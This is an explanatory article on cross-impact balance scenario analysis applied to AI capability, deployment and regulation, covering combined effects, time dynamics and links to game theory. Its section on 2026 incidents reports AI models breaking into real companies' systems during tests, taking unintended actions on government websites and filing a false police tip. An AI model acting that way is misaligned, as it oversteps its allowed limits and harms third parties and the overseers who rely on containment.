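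The deployment example needs only one auxiliary descriptor, "powerful and strictly regulated", which is either "yes" or "no". It joins two conditions with AND, so it can use the same scores as the agreement example. Powerful AI and strict rules each give "yes" +1, while weak AI and light rules each give "yes" −2. The next table shows the scores for wide deployment, and narrow deployment gets the opposite scores.

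| Capability and rules | From capability | From rules | From the auxiliary descriptor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, light | +1 | +1 | −1 (no) | +1 |
| Weak, strict | +1 | −1 | −1 (no) | −1 |
| Powerful, light | −1 | +1 | −1 (no) | −1 |
| Powerful, strict | −1 | −1 | +3 (yes) | +1 |

All four cases now come out as the experts intended, but the score for powerful AI's effect on wide deployment is −1, which few experts would give if asked how capability affects deployment. The auxiliary descriptor requires a lower score for powerful systems than for weak ones. The −1 now represents the effect of capability under light rules, and the auxiliary descriptor corrects it when the rules are strict, so a reader who takes it as the general effect of capability will misunderstand the matrix.

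An auxiliary descriptor called "the rules suit the technology" would be easier to read, but the analyst would need another auxiliary descriptor to calculate it. It would be "yes" for weak systems under light rules and for powerful systems under strict ones, which is the pattern that addition can't produce.

The repair also affects succession. Suppose AI is weak, rules are light and deployment is wide, and then AI becomes powerful and rules become strict at the same moment. Deployment should stay wide. But under the usual global rule, the auxiliary descriptor is still at "no" when the program recalculates deployment, so the total is −3 and deployment turns narrow. One step later, the auxiliary descriptor has updated and deployment is wide again. Someone reading the steps as a story would see firms withdraw their systems and then bring them back, which none of the experts predicted. The adiabatic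 rule avoids this if the auxiliary descriptor comes first in the order. Attractor weights also change, because half of the starting scenarios now contain an auxiliary descriptor that contradicts its own definition.

### Why existence is not enough

The theorem shows that a suitable matrix exists, but not that experts could supply it. The difference is easy to see with the "extended" matrices that Weimer-Jehle also defines, in which a descriptor can influence itself. An analyst could merge all the descriptors into one, whose states are entire scenarios, and have each scenario give +1 to whichever scenario should follow it and 0 to the rest. A scenario that should be stable would give +1 to itself. This matrix can reproduce any set of results, but only because the analyst wrote the results into it. For the German energy study by Ross and Ross, it would have about 206 trillion cells.

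An auxiliary descriptor is a milder case of the same thing. The analyst could add "powerful and strictly regulated" only because somebody had already noticed that the effect of rules depends on capability. Pairwise scores wouldn't have revealed it. The theorem therefore shows that CIB can include such effects, but it gives no reason to trust an expert matrix if nobody asked the experts about them.

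Weimer-Jehle also describes CIB as equivalent to a universal computer, or Turing machine. This is imprecise, because a Turing machine has unlimited memory, while a given matrix has a fixed number of scenarios and is therefore a finite-state machine. No single matrix could compare two numbers of any length, for example, because storing a long enough first number would take more scenarios than the matrix has. This limit doesn't affect scenario work, where every list of states is finite.

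### Practical repairs

Auxiliary descriptors are one of several ways to handle combined effects. Ross and Ross used a *threshold rule*, which changes a score when a condition holds. In their matrix, fast permitting promotes a strong electricity grid, and the rule adds 1 to that score if public acceptance is also high. The simulated panel reasoned that public acceptance and fast permitting together get more grid built. The extra point changes the outcome only when a strong grid would otherwise tie or trail by no more than a point.

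A bigger adjustment can reverse an influence. Strict rules could have an influence of −2 on wide deployment by default and +2 if AI is powerful, with the signs reversed for light rules. If capability has no other influence on deployment, this gives the right result for all four combinations of rules and capability. For each number, experts also get a question they can understand, such as how strict rules affect the deployment of powerful AI.

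If many influences depend on the same descriptor, writing a separate matrix for each of its states is tidier. Weimer-Jehle does this in his book for an example on mobility demand, where the descriptor that sets the context has two states. From each matrix, the analyst keeps only the consistent scenarios that contain the state for which that matrix is valid. This becomes unwieldy with several such descriptors, since two with three states each already require nine matrices.

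Merging capability and regulation into a single descriptor also works. Its states would be combinations such as "powerful, strict", and experts would score each combination's influence on deployment. But the merged descriptor has to influence itself, or the model would lose any effect of regulation on capability.

Analysts can also forbid combinations. *PyCIB Cross-Impact Balance (CIB) Analysis Package*, by the GitHub user ag-ross, documents three kinds of rule: two states may not occur together, one state requires another, or a descriptor may take only certain states. Each rule involves at most two descriptors, so none can express an effect that depends on a third. The Centre for Future Generations excluded triplets of answers as well as pairs. But even a ban on triplets can only delete scenarios, so bans are best kept for combinations that are impossible. For example, a ban could remove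 powerful, lightly regulated AI in wide deployment, but it couldn't restore the version with narrow deployment if the scores had already ruled that out.

The costs below are for a matrix of fifteen three-state descriptors in which the effect of regulation on deployment depends on capability.

| Repair | Work for the experts | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary descriptor | 6 new scores and 18 old ones to review | Old scores change their meaning |
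| Merged descriptor | 27 scores in place of 18 | The separate effects of capability and regulation |
| Forbidden combination | One rule | How strong the objection was |
| Threshold rule | One score for each cell it changes | The matrix alone no longer gives the results |
| Separate matrices | 18 new scores | Which differences between the matrices matter |

An auxiliary descriptor also needs 12 scores that follow from its definition. A merged descriptor needs 756 that the analyst can calculate by adding existing scores.

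For one or two dependencies, threshold rules are usually the best choice, because experts can state them in a sentence and readers can disagree with them. The rules have to appear next to the published matrix. PyCIB keeps them separate from the table of scores, and ag-ross presents them as part of simulations over several periods, so an analyst who also lists the consistent scenarios has to make sure that the same rules apply to that list. Bans need similar care, because PyCIB doesn't enforce them in those simulations by default. An auxiliary descriptor makes more sense when people already talk about the combination and it affects several other factors. "Certified frontier AI" might qualify if certification also influenced public trust and exports.

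### AI influences that may need a repair

The combination of powerful open-weight models and weak safeguards may not need special treatment. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so one expert may think that either open weights or weak safeguards are enough for widespread misuse, while another may think that misuse requires both. Adding impact scores can represent either view. Other descriptors are more likely to cause problems, because capability and deployment also affect misuse and their scores could outweigh the condition the expert had in mind. If experts believe that certain safeguards would make large-scale misuse practically impossible, the analyst needs a very large negative score or a ban on scenarios that combine those safeguards with large-scale misuse.

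A narrow lead combined with automated AI research is a harder case. At the Centre for Future Generations' threshold for automation, research runs at least three times faster, so a six-month lead is worth at least 18 months of progress at the old pace. Two countries separated by a narrow lead might stay fairly calm while research is slow, because neither expects to win soon, but start racing once automation lets a small advantage grow quickly. A wide lead might have the opposite effect. The country behind would race while it could still catch up, and would prefer to negotiate once automation had put the leader out of reach. This is debatable, since a country that can't catch up might turn to sabotage. But an ordinary CIB matrix can't represent the view of an expert who believes it, for the same reason as in the deployment example.

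Opposite scores from different experts can also be a sign that one factor's effect depends on another. In the four-descriptor matrix, the two experts who disagreed about whether wide deployment helps or hinders strict regulation may have been assuming different levels of public alarm. If so, the analyst should record that condition instead of averaging the scores to zero.

The analyst can look for such cases by asking, for every nonzero influence, whether any other descriptor on the list would reverse its direction. If about half of the 210 possible influences in a fifteen-descriptor matrix are nonzero, that is roughly 105 short questions. It would be quicker to check only the consistent scenarios, asking whether each score still makes sense given the other states in the scenario. That can expose scenarios the program wrongly accepted, but the experts never see the ones it wrongly rejected.

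## When influences change over time

The score for an influence may be right for 2027 but wrong for 2035. Businesses that barely use AI have little reason to lobby against strict rules, but they gain a strong one if they reach the point where they can't operate without it. Standard cross-impact balance analysis has only one score for the influence of AI adoption on regulation, because the experts fill in one matrix for one time horizon.

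The results have no time dimension either. A consistent scenario is a resting point, in which no descriptor is under pressure to change. A list of these scenarios doesn't show whether the world could reach any of them from today's situation, how it would get there, or how long that would take.

For example, Ross and colleagues list five consistent scenarios for the German energy matrix of Ross and Ross, including two in which the country stays locked into fossil fuels. But those two are rarely reached when every descriptor starts in its middle state. When Ross ran the matrix forward from there, almost no runs ended in high emissions unless he treated the scores themselves as uncertain.

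### Succession steps are not years

Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) stress in *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* that classical succession is a tool for finding consistent scenarios and need not represent real behaviour. Readers can easily mistake the sequence of scenarios it produces for a history.

The test case has three descriptors (population, income and education) with three states each. When all the descriptors update at once, eight of the 27 starting scenarios end in a cycle, and the only one that ends in the trap of high population, low income and low education is the trap itself. When the descriptors are ranked by speed and only the fastest inconsistent one updates, the cycle disappears and six starting scenarios end in the trap. Both cases use the same scores, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about speed.

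Schweizer and colleagues add that succession makes sense only for reversible descriptors, such as economic growth, and not for a technological breakthrough, which can't be undone. In the four-descriptor AI example, progress is reversible because it can switch between fast and slow. But if the analyst included a descriptor such as "anyone can download a model that does AI research", they would need a rule that keeps it at "yes" once it gets there, because nobody can recall the copies.

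Instead of using succession, Ross and colleagues imagine a steady outside push on a consistent scenario and calculate how strong it must be to move the system to another one. In the German matrix, moving from the net-zero scenario to an intermediate one takes a push of 4.22 units. The reverse takes 4.82, or 14 per cent more, and moving between fossil lock-in and net zero takes about 10. The calculation uses only the influences at the starting scenario, so the figures for long moves are rough indicators of difficulty.

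The same calculation gives the order in which the descriptors respond, but in model time. To convert this into calendar time, Ross and colleagues suggest asking the experts how long the fastest descriptor would take to react. That single duration wouldn't be enough for AI, because their equations pull every displaced descriptor back at the same basic rate, so differences in speed can come only from the influences between descriptors. A law and a software product with no outside influences would adjust equally fast. The duration rescales the whole time axis, so it can't make the law adjust more slowly than the software.

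### A matrix for each period

The obvious remedy is to have the experts score each period separately. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (Zhao, 2023) proposes a simple version in which the experts agree on one set of descriptors and states, then fill in a matrix for every period in one go. The program finds the consistent scenarios for each period and their weights. The analyst then joins the highest-weighted scenario from each period into a chain, which Zhao calls the most probable path.

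The weights are a poor basis for that claim because they depend on the update rule, and because a scenario that many imaginary starting points lead to isn't necessarily likely from the real one. Zhao also recognises that a symmetrical matrix can give an extremely good and an extremely bad scenario the same weight, so the chain might jump from one to the other. The invented AI matrix in which businesses lobby against strict rules has this problem, because its boom and standstill scenarios always have equal weights. Without the lobbying, the matrix has only a cycle, and since Zhao's procedure ignores cycles, the chain would have a gap.

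To break the tie, Zhao proposes giving better states higher values when studying development, or worse states higher values when studying decline, and combining these values with the weights. However, an analyst who gives better states higher values will tend to find a path of improvement. Experts could also vote on the scenarios to break the tie.

A more basic problem is that the scenario chosen for one period has no effect on the calculation for the next. A chain could therefore include a worldwide ban on large AI models in 2030 and their routine use in 2035, with nothing to explain the change. Scoring each period separately also adds considerable work, since six descriptors with three states each need 270 scores for one period and 1,350 for five.

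Broska, Vögele and colleagues (2022) also linked scenarios into pathways up to 2040 in *On the Future(s) of Energy Communities in the German Energy Transition*. Their 28 descriptors cover groups of citizens who generate renewable energy together and the conditions that help or hinder them. They relied less on expert opinion than most CIB studies and drew on case studies, interviews and three surveys, including two experiments in which people chose between options. They concluded that an energy transition led by such groups is unlikely to succeed if current trends continue, and that several conditions, such as regulations and financial support, would have to change at the same time.

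Similar experiments could inform some AI scores. Researchers could ask managers to choose between AI products that differ in price, error rate and certification, then estimate from their choices how much each feature matters. The results would help with the matrix for the next few years but would be less useful for a later period, when the managers may have quite different products and competitors.

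### Branches and regimes

In a branching approach, the results for one period determine the matrix for the next. Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer (*How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures*, 2019) object that energy scenarios often extend trends in a straight line, although central variables have changed abruptly in the past. As Zhao describes their method, some descriptors have thresholds, and if a consistent scenario for the first period crosses one, the researchers build a new matrix for the second period. The scenarios form a tree, so a reader can trace any ending back to the start along a single path.

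This solves the carry-over problem because each branch includes its own earlier outcomes. But the researchers don't know which matrices they will need until they have the previous period's results, so they may have to go back to the experts repeatedly. If each matrix produces two consistent scenarios and each of those needs its own matrix, three periods require up to seven matrices.

Ross's framework allows *regimes*, which are named matrices for different kinds of world. The analyst can hold one regime fixed for the whole pathway or write a rule that switches between them depending on the current scenario and what came before. Experts then score only a few matrices in advance, instead of one for every branch. Ross defined this switching but didn't try it out.

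### Four ways to disturb a pathway

Ross's study in April 2026 is the fullest attempt to separate the reasons why pathways differ. He ran the German matrix 500 times for each of four types of run, in six periods from 2025 to 2050. In each period, the program changed the most inconsistent descriptor, recalculated the scores and repeated this up to seven times. The four types were:

- **Disequilibrium:** the scores change slightly at random in every period, and the changes in 2030 are 4.5 times as large as usual, to show how pathways respond to a single bad period.
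- **Extremes:** each pathway stays in one of three regimes, with a baseline, moderate or stress version of the matrix.
- **Unexpected outcomes:** the program redraws every score in each period from a range around the panel's value, and adds other random disturbances.
- **Exogenous shocks:** random disturbances affect the scores and the totals, but the underlying matrix stays the same. These runs serve as a comparison.

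For each period, the program recorded the scenario's margin, how many descriptors differed from the first consistent scenario that succession would reach, and how many steps it would take to reach it. It also added up the negative margins along each pathway to give a "burden".

In the disequilibrium runs, an average of 43 per cent of the six periods (about 2.6) ended in an inconsistent scenario. The mean burden was 16.5 points, which is an average shortfall of roughly 6.4 points per inconsistent period.

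Those figures partly reflect the limit of seven changes. The baseline matrix pulls most pathways towards a net-zero scenario in which most of the 15 descriptors have left their middle states. Seven changes, each to one descriptor, aren't enough to reach it in the first period, even without a shock. Ross set the limit because otherwise most periods would end in that one scenario and the pathways would look much the same. The 43 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how often Germany's energy system would be out of balance.

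In the runs with an uncertain matrix, 14 of the 500 pathways (2.8 per cent) ended in high emissions. This was the only outcome that met Ross's definition of unexpected, which is occurring in fewer than 15 per cent of runs. The finding is useful because an analyst who trusted the central scores would probably have missed it.

The percentage depends heavily on how uncertain the scores become. Ross and Ross's simulated panel agreed that the spread should grow by half by 2050, but in these runs it grows sixfold. For a score with the lowest confidence, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 points to 9, on a scale from −3 to +3. The program moves any draw outside the scale to the nearest end, so in 2050 about three quarters of the draws for such a score are exactly −3 or +3, and a score of +2 comes out negative about 41 per cent of the time.

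The three extreme regimes are hard to interpret for a different reason. Ross made the moderate and stress matrices by multiplying scores in the original, for example raising all influences to and from climate policy by 40 per cent, rather than by asking the panel about different worlds. He also varied the size of the random shocks between regimes, so if two regimes produce different results, the cause could be the matrix, the shocks or both.

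Ross acknowledges this. He calls many of his settings conventional or illustrative, didn't run a full sensitivity analysis, and doesn't claim that the results would hold under other settings. He also warns that CIB stepped through time is "not dynamics in the sense economists validate against data". An economist can estimate from past data how far and how fast investment responds to a change in prices, whereas an expert who scores an influence as +2 says only that it is moderately strong. Running that score through six periods produces what looks like an economic projection but is still structured judgement, and Ross considers it inadmissible to present the result as quantitative analysis of how a real system adjusts.

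### Fast systems and slow laws

AI capability can change within months, while laws take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the Act became law in 2024, and the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

Shorter periods help with this, provided slow descriptors can't change in every period. The four-descriptor AI matrix without lobbying, which produced the six-step cycle, shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose each step represents six months and regulation can change only every eighth step, or every four years. These durations are invented, like the scores.

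Under light rules, progress becomes fast, deployment wide and incidents frequent within a year, and then nothing changes until regulators can act. Once the rules become strict, progress slows, deployment shrinks and incidents become rare within a year, and this lasts until the rules can be relaxed. The model is in one of these two scenarios three quarters of the time. Both have a margin of −2, so standard CIB would reject them. When one factor changes much more slowly than the others, an inconsistent scenario can last for years, so planners may need to prepare for it.

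A self-influence entry for regulation represents resistance to change, not delay. If strict rules promote strict rules with +3, the other descriptors have to outweigh those 3 points before the rules change. Once they do, the rules change in the next step, whereas a parliament that fully agrees on a law may still need two years to pass it. Separate regime matrices don't capture the delay either if the influences stay the same and only their timing differs.

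The delays are easier to base on evidence than most scores are. For capability, analysts can use the test results and release dates of successive models. For regulation, they can measure how long comparable laws took to go from proposal to enforcement. They should measure separately the delay for measures that governments can impose without new legislation, which may take only weeks. The matrix can stay the same throughout, so using twelve half-year periods instead of one horizon needn't add any scores.

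### AI that does AI research

AI systems increasingly help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code output per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level.

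Both figures suggest that the influence of AI capability on AI progress is growing quickly, but neither measures how strong it is. Anthropic used its own models, which it sells, to rate who led the work. Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that work had taken 26 per cent of the total time and now took none, and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Reaching the Centre for Future Generations' threshold of a threefold acceleration would require cutting total research time by two thirds. Code is an even less direct measure, because more code may only mean more experiments waiting for computing power.

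A regular CIB matrix leaves out capability's influence on itself because its diagonal cells, where a descriptor's row meets its own column, are empty. Weimer-Jehle's extended matrices allow such an entry, but its effect may surprise readers.

Suppose that in the invented matrix with lobbying, fast progress promotes itself by +2, and the experts reverse the signs for slow progress. The margin for capability then rises from 6 to 10 in the boom. It rises by the same amount in the standstill, because slow progress now promotes itself too. In the matrix without lobbying, a score of +3 for this self-influence is enough to match the largest combined opposing influence of the other descriptors. If the program keeps the current state when scores tie, progress then stays fast in the eight starting scenarios where it was fast and slow in the other eight.

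Even if the experts gave slow progress no influence on itself and let only fast progress sustain itself, the entry for fast progress would make that state harder to leave without making progress any faster. If the descriptor is the level of capability in 2030, the entry makes even less sense, because highly capable AI in 2030 would count as a reason for itself.

Even with an empty diagonal, a descriptor can influence itself through other descriptors. In the German net-zero scenario, Ross and colleagues calculate that a sustained push to increase pressure over energy security would eventually reduce that pressure through its effects on the rest of the system. Analysts can represent feedback in AI research the same way, by adding a descriptor for the share of that research done by AI. Capability influences this share, which in turn influences further progress. Experts can then discuss these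 two influences separately, and other factors can affect the loop. For example, a chip shortage could weaken the effect on progress, or regulators could restrict the use of unreleased models for research.

Shorter periods make the loop more realistic, because AI systems from one period help build those of the next. The PyCIB software allows "cyclic" descriptors, whose state depends on their state in the previous period. An analyst could use one for capability, so that a period in which AI leads most research makes higher capability more likely in the next. Accelerating growth remains a problem, though, because once capability reaches its highest state, further progress has no effect on the results.

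To score how strongly AI's share of research influences progress, analysts would need to know how much sooner a team reaches a given result with AI than without it, using the same computing power. Companies could measure this by randomly assigning comparable projects to teams with and without the latest model. Tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of capability would also help, although human researchers contribute to reducing that amount too. Until such data exist, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the influence deserves a +1 or a +3.

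### When the matrix itself changes

An abrupt event can change the influences as well as the states. After a disaster caused by AI, regulators might respond to minor incidents that they would previously have ignored. Incidents would then have a stronger influence on regulation. Changing the incidents descriptor from "rare" to "frequent" wouldn't capture this, and neither would adding random noise to the scores. Ross and Ross state that their shocks are disturbances around the panel's scores and do not explicitly model a break between regimes. They say that modeling one would require fundamental extensions to the method.

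Regime matrices are the right tool here, and they needn't double the experts' work. The two invented AI matrices, which differ only in the lobbying, could represent the same economy before and after businesses become dependent on AI. The experts would score the first matrix in full, then go through it again and mark only the influences that dependence would change.

The outcome then depends on the order of events, even with the same starting scenario and the same two matrices. Suppose AI is in wide use under light rules, incidents are frequent, and a strict law takes four years to pass. If businesses become dependent on AI after three years of wide use, the second matrix applies before the law passes. Light regulation now scores +1 and strict regulation −1, so the law fails and the boom becomes a consistent scenario. If dependence takes five years, the law passes first, deployment shrinks,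 and the switch to the second matrix doesn't happen.

This requires shorter periods, because a single five-year period would hide which event came first. Self-influence entries don't help, because the change is in how one descriptor affects another.

The switch needs an observable trigger. "Businesses depend on AI" is too vague, but a survey could ask firms how long they could operate without it, and the analyst could set the threshold at, say, half of them answering less than a week. Lobbying records would provide some evidence for the changed score. For the regime after a disaster, the best evidence is probably how regulators in aviation, nuclear power or medicine behaved before and after major accidents. There are few such cases, and AI differs from all of them, so the experts should score that matrix with less confidence. They would also have to estimate how long each change takes, since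 neither matrix includes this.

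## Governments and companies as factors

Cross-impact balance analysis has no separate category for decisions. Weimer-Jehle counts policy decisions and business strategies among the typical descriptors, along with environmental and technological changes, and the program treats them all the same way. In the invented AI matrices, regulation becomes strict as soon as strict regulation has the higher score. Actual ministers and legislators decide to change the rules, and they can consider what will happen next, as can the directors of a company that is about to release a model.

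### What it means to favour a decision

An expert who says that cheap computing power promotes fast progress in AI is describing a cause. But if she says that frequent incidents promote strict regulation, she could mean that incidents are a good reason for strict rules, or that they put politicians under pressure to adopt them. Someone who thinks any sensible government would act might score the reason as +3, while someone who has watched public outrage fade within weeks might score the pressure as +1.

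The standard question is whether one fact is a hint that another is true, so experts' scores should be predictions based on the pressure the first puts on the second. But experts on AI policy often have strong views about what governments should do. If those views influence the scores, governments in the consistent scenarios will behave as the experts would like. The analyst can guard against this by asking the experts for a past case in which a government responded the way they predict.

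### Descriptors as players

The consistency test resembles an equilibrium in game theory, and the match is in fact exact. Simon and Apt (2012), in *Social Network Games*, define a *polymatrix game* as one in which a player's choice always has the same influence on another player's payoff, whatever the remaining players do. Each player's payoff is the sum of what they get from every other player separately:

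pⱼ(z) = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ(zⱼ, zᵢ)

We can treat each descriptor as a player and each of its states as a strategy. If aⱼᵢ(zⱼ, zᵢ) is the score Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ), a player's payoff is the impact score of its chosen state. In a *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, every player picks one strategy instead of choosing at random, and no player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice. This payoff condition is the same inequality as the consistency test, and it treats ties the same way.

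| Cross-impact balance analysis | Game theory |
|---|---|
| Descriptor | Player |
| State | Strategy |
| Impact score of the chosen state | Payoff |
| Consistent scenario | Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium |
| Global succession | Simultaneous best response |

A player's *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. In simultaneous best response, all players switch together to their best response to the others' previous choices, just as global succession moves all inconsistent descriptors simultaneously. Weimer-Jehle includes the analogy with game theory in an appendix to his book.

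The parallel lets analysts borrow results from game theory. Simon and Apt describe three consumers in a ring who each want to use the same product as one neighbour. No product is available to all three, so somebody always wants to switch and the game has no equilibrium. They also prove that deciding whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can easily test 14 million combinations, but an analyst who adds several descriptors for every government and company can't count on a shortcut that always works.

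### Why some matrices always have a consistent scenario

Weimer-Jehle's proof that a matrix always has a consistent scenario if any two states influence each other equally also has a counterpart in game theory. Polymatrix games with this symmetry, which *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) calls "coordination games", are a type of *potential game*. *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) explains that a potential game has a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy, so the function's highest point is an equilibrium. In a symmetric matrix, this function is half the sum of the chosen states' scores, which is the sum Weimer-Jehle used in his proof.

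The scores don't have to be equal from the start. In the invented AI matrix, the influence of fast progress on wide deployment is +2, while the influence in the other direction is only +1. Doubling all the influences on progress makes the two equal and leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. Rescaling can't do the same for incidents and regulation, because frequent incidents promote strict rules while strict rules hinder frequent incidents, and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. The game of matching pennies has the same structure. Two people each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have won by showing the other side.

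Directed influences are one of CIB's attractions, but they are also why a matrix may have no consistent scenario. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Constrained Pure Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, describe the same contrast for players who benefit from agreeing with their neighbours. An equilibrium exists if the benefit is always mutual, but may not if the benefit can run one way.

Even a potential game can cycle if all players move at once. Suppose two governments each want their AI rules to match the other's, but one has strict rules and the other has light ones. If both switch, they are still mismatched, and at the next step they both switch back. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) proves that random potential games between two players with sufficiently many options quickly end in a two-step cycle of this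 kind. In the paper's simulations, games with three or more players usually reached an equilibrium quickly. Real governments would probably notice the problem after one switch, or talk to each other beforehand.

### What the players cannot do

Governments bargain because they care what other governments do, but a CIB matrix can't record that concern. In this invented example, governments A and B can each race to build advanced AI or hold back. The table gives A's scores in two versions of the matrix. B's scores are the same with A and B swapped.

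| A's choice | B's choice | A's score, no gain from a deal | A's score, gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | +2 | +2 |
| Hold back | Race | −2 | −2 |
| Race | Hold back | +1 | +6 |
| Hold back | Hold back | −1 | +4 |

In both versions, racing scores higher for A whatever B does, so the only consistent scenario is a race. If these were real payoffs, though, the right-hand column would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would get 4 if both held back and only 2 if both raced, so they would have a reason to negotiate, whereas in the other version both would prefer a race to holding back together.

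The only difference between the two versions is that one adds 5 points to every score A receives when B holds back. Adding the same number to a whole row never changes the results of CIB, so both matrices give the same results, although a diplomat would treat them as completely different situations. We can't tell from the experts' scores which version applies, because the experts compare A's options with each other and never have to say which of B's choices A would prefer.

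The analyst could add a descriptor for a binding agreement that strongly promotes holding back. But the experts would then have to score whether the governments would reach one, a question that a model of bargaining would help answer.

Other kinds of strategic behaviour are missing for similar reasons:

- **Looking ahead.** In the AI matrix without lobbying, regulators relax the rules once incidents become rare. A regulator who expected this to start another boom might keep the rules, but the scenario with strict rules and rare incidents fails the test by 2 points.
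- **Commitment.** A government that binds itself to act after the next serious accident can change how companies behave today. In the matrix, strict rules have an influence only when they are in place.
- **Bluffing.** A company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or frighten a rival. Others then react to what they believe about its capability, while the descriptor contains only the true level.
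- **Reacting to the scenarios.** If a government publishes a scenario in which AI escapes control, legislators may act to prevent it. That would be a good outcome, but the matrix has no descriptor for its own publication.

### Few decision-makers or many

A defender of the method can reply that descriptors summarise overall tendencies and are not meant to be actors. The Cascade Institute, for example, uses whole global systems as descriptors, such as the world's energy system, which has no strategy. Experts can also allow for foresight in the scores. If they believe regulators remember the last boom, they can give rare incidents no influence towards light rules. The scenario with strict rules and rare incidents then passes the consistency check because strict and light rules tie.

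This defence is convincing for the adoption of AI, which depends on millions of firms and people, few of whom consider how their choice will affect the total. It is weaker for the release of the most capable models, because a handful of companies make those decisions while watching each other. A new chief executive at one company, or a private deal between two, could reverse the supposed tendency.

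*Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) draws on an older classification of organisations' environments. In one type, an organisation faces others like itself that react to its moves, the situation game theory describes. In a more turbulent type, everyone's actions also affect the wider world in ways that nobody can readily understand. AI companies and governments arguably face the turbulent type. If so, a game-theoretic model that assumes perfect foresight would be no more realistic than CIB. For the few decisions that involve two or three identifiable parties, analysts could study the bargaining separately and use the result to set or check the scores.

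### Incidents and regulation in 2026

In the invented matrix, frequent incidents promote strict regulation, and events in 2026 offer a rough test of that assumption. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic,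 October 2026) adds that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

By mid-October, about eleven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

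The order of events fits a positive score, but it doesn't show how high the score should be. The Commission gained its powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers on 2 August, three days after the first disclosure. It might have used them soon even without the incidents, and there is no similar regulator that gained the same powers but had no incidents to compare it with.

The American lawsuit is weaker evidence. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the technology. The incidents may have encouraged the plaintiffs, but the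 timing alone doesn't establish that.

| Who acted | What they did by early December 2026 | Stricter regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Reportedly questioned two companies and planned investigations | Enforcement of an existing law, no new law |
| Nonprofits in the US | Sued five companies to halt development | Only if the court agrees |
| Anthropic | Suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations | No, a company's own decision |

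The four-descriptor matrix cannot represent Anthropic's suspension. Incidents led the company to change its testing, which should make some further incidents less likely even without action by regulators. To include this effect, the analyst would need another descriptor, such as the strength of safeguards around tests.

Regulators can also respond only to incidents they know about. In July, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Because companies partly control when such cases become public, "disclosed incidents" would be a better descriptor than "incidents" for modeling influences on regulation. But disclosure is a strategic decision, since a company that expects an investigation may hesitate to report.

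### One descriptor for all regulation

AI regulation at the end of 2026 was hard to classify as "strict" or "light". The EU had a law with large fines and had just started to enforce it. In the United States, according to the Government Office for Science, policy had moved from prioritising safety to a largely unregulated approach that puts growth first. An expert thinking of the EU would therefore score the influence of regulation on progress differently from one thinking of the United States, and both could be right.

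A single descriptor also combines passing a law with enforcing it. Passing a law can take years, while an authority that already has the powers can send questions within weeks. Their effects differ too, since an unenforced law may cost careful companies money without affecting careless ones. The reach of an existing law may also be in dispute. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts the tests in which the models escaped outside the EU's rules.

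Splitting regulation into enactment and enforcement, each for the EU and the US, would replace one yes-or-no descriptor with four. The small AI matrix would grow from four descriptors to seven, and from 48 scores to 168. It would also need a rule excluding scenarios where enforcement is active but no law has been enacted.

### Linked matrices

A single matrix soon becomes too large as the analyst adds countries and more descriptors for each. Schweizer and Kurniawan (2016), in *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors*, propose "linked CIB", which divides a large matrix into several smaller ones based on the pattern of the judgements. For example, if two regions have no direct influence on each other but both influence the world economy, each region can have its own matrix. The analyst then assembles complete scenarios from the parts.

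Kemp-Benedict and colleagues allow influences between levels to be either weak or absent. In their invented example, a national government deals with its neighbours, and all of them operate within a world described by trade, security and economic performance. The world level has 36 possible scenarios, four of which are consistent.

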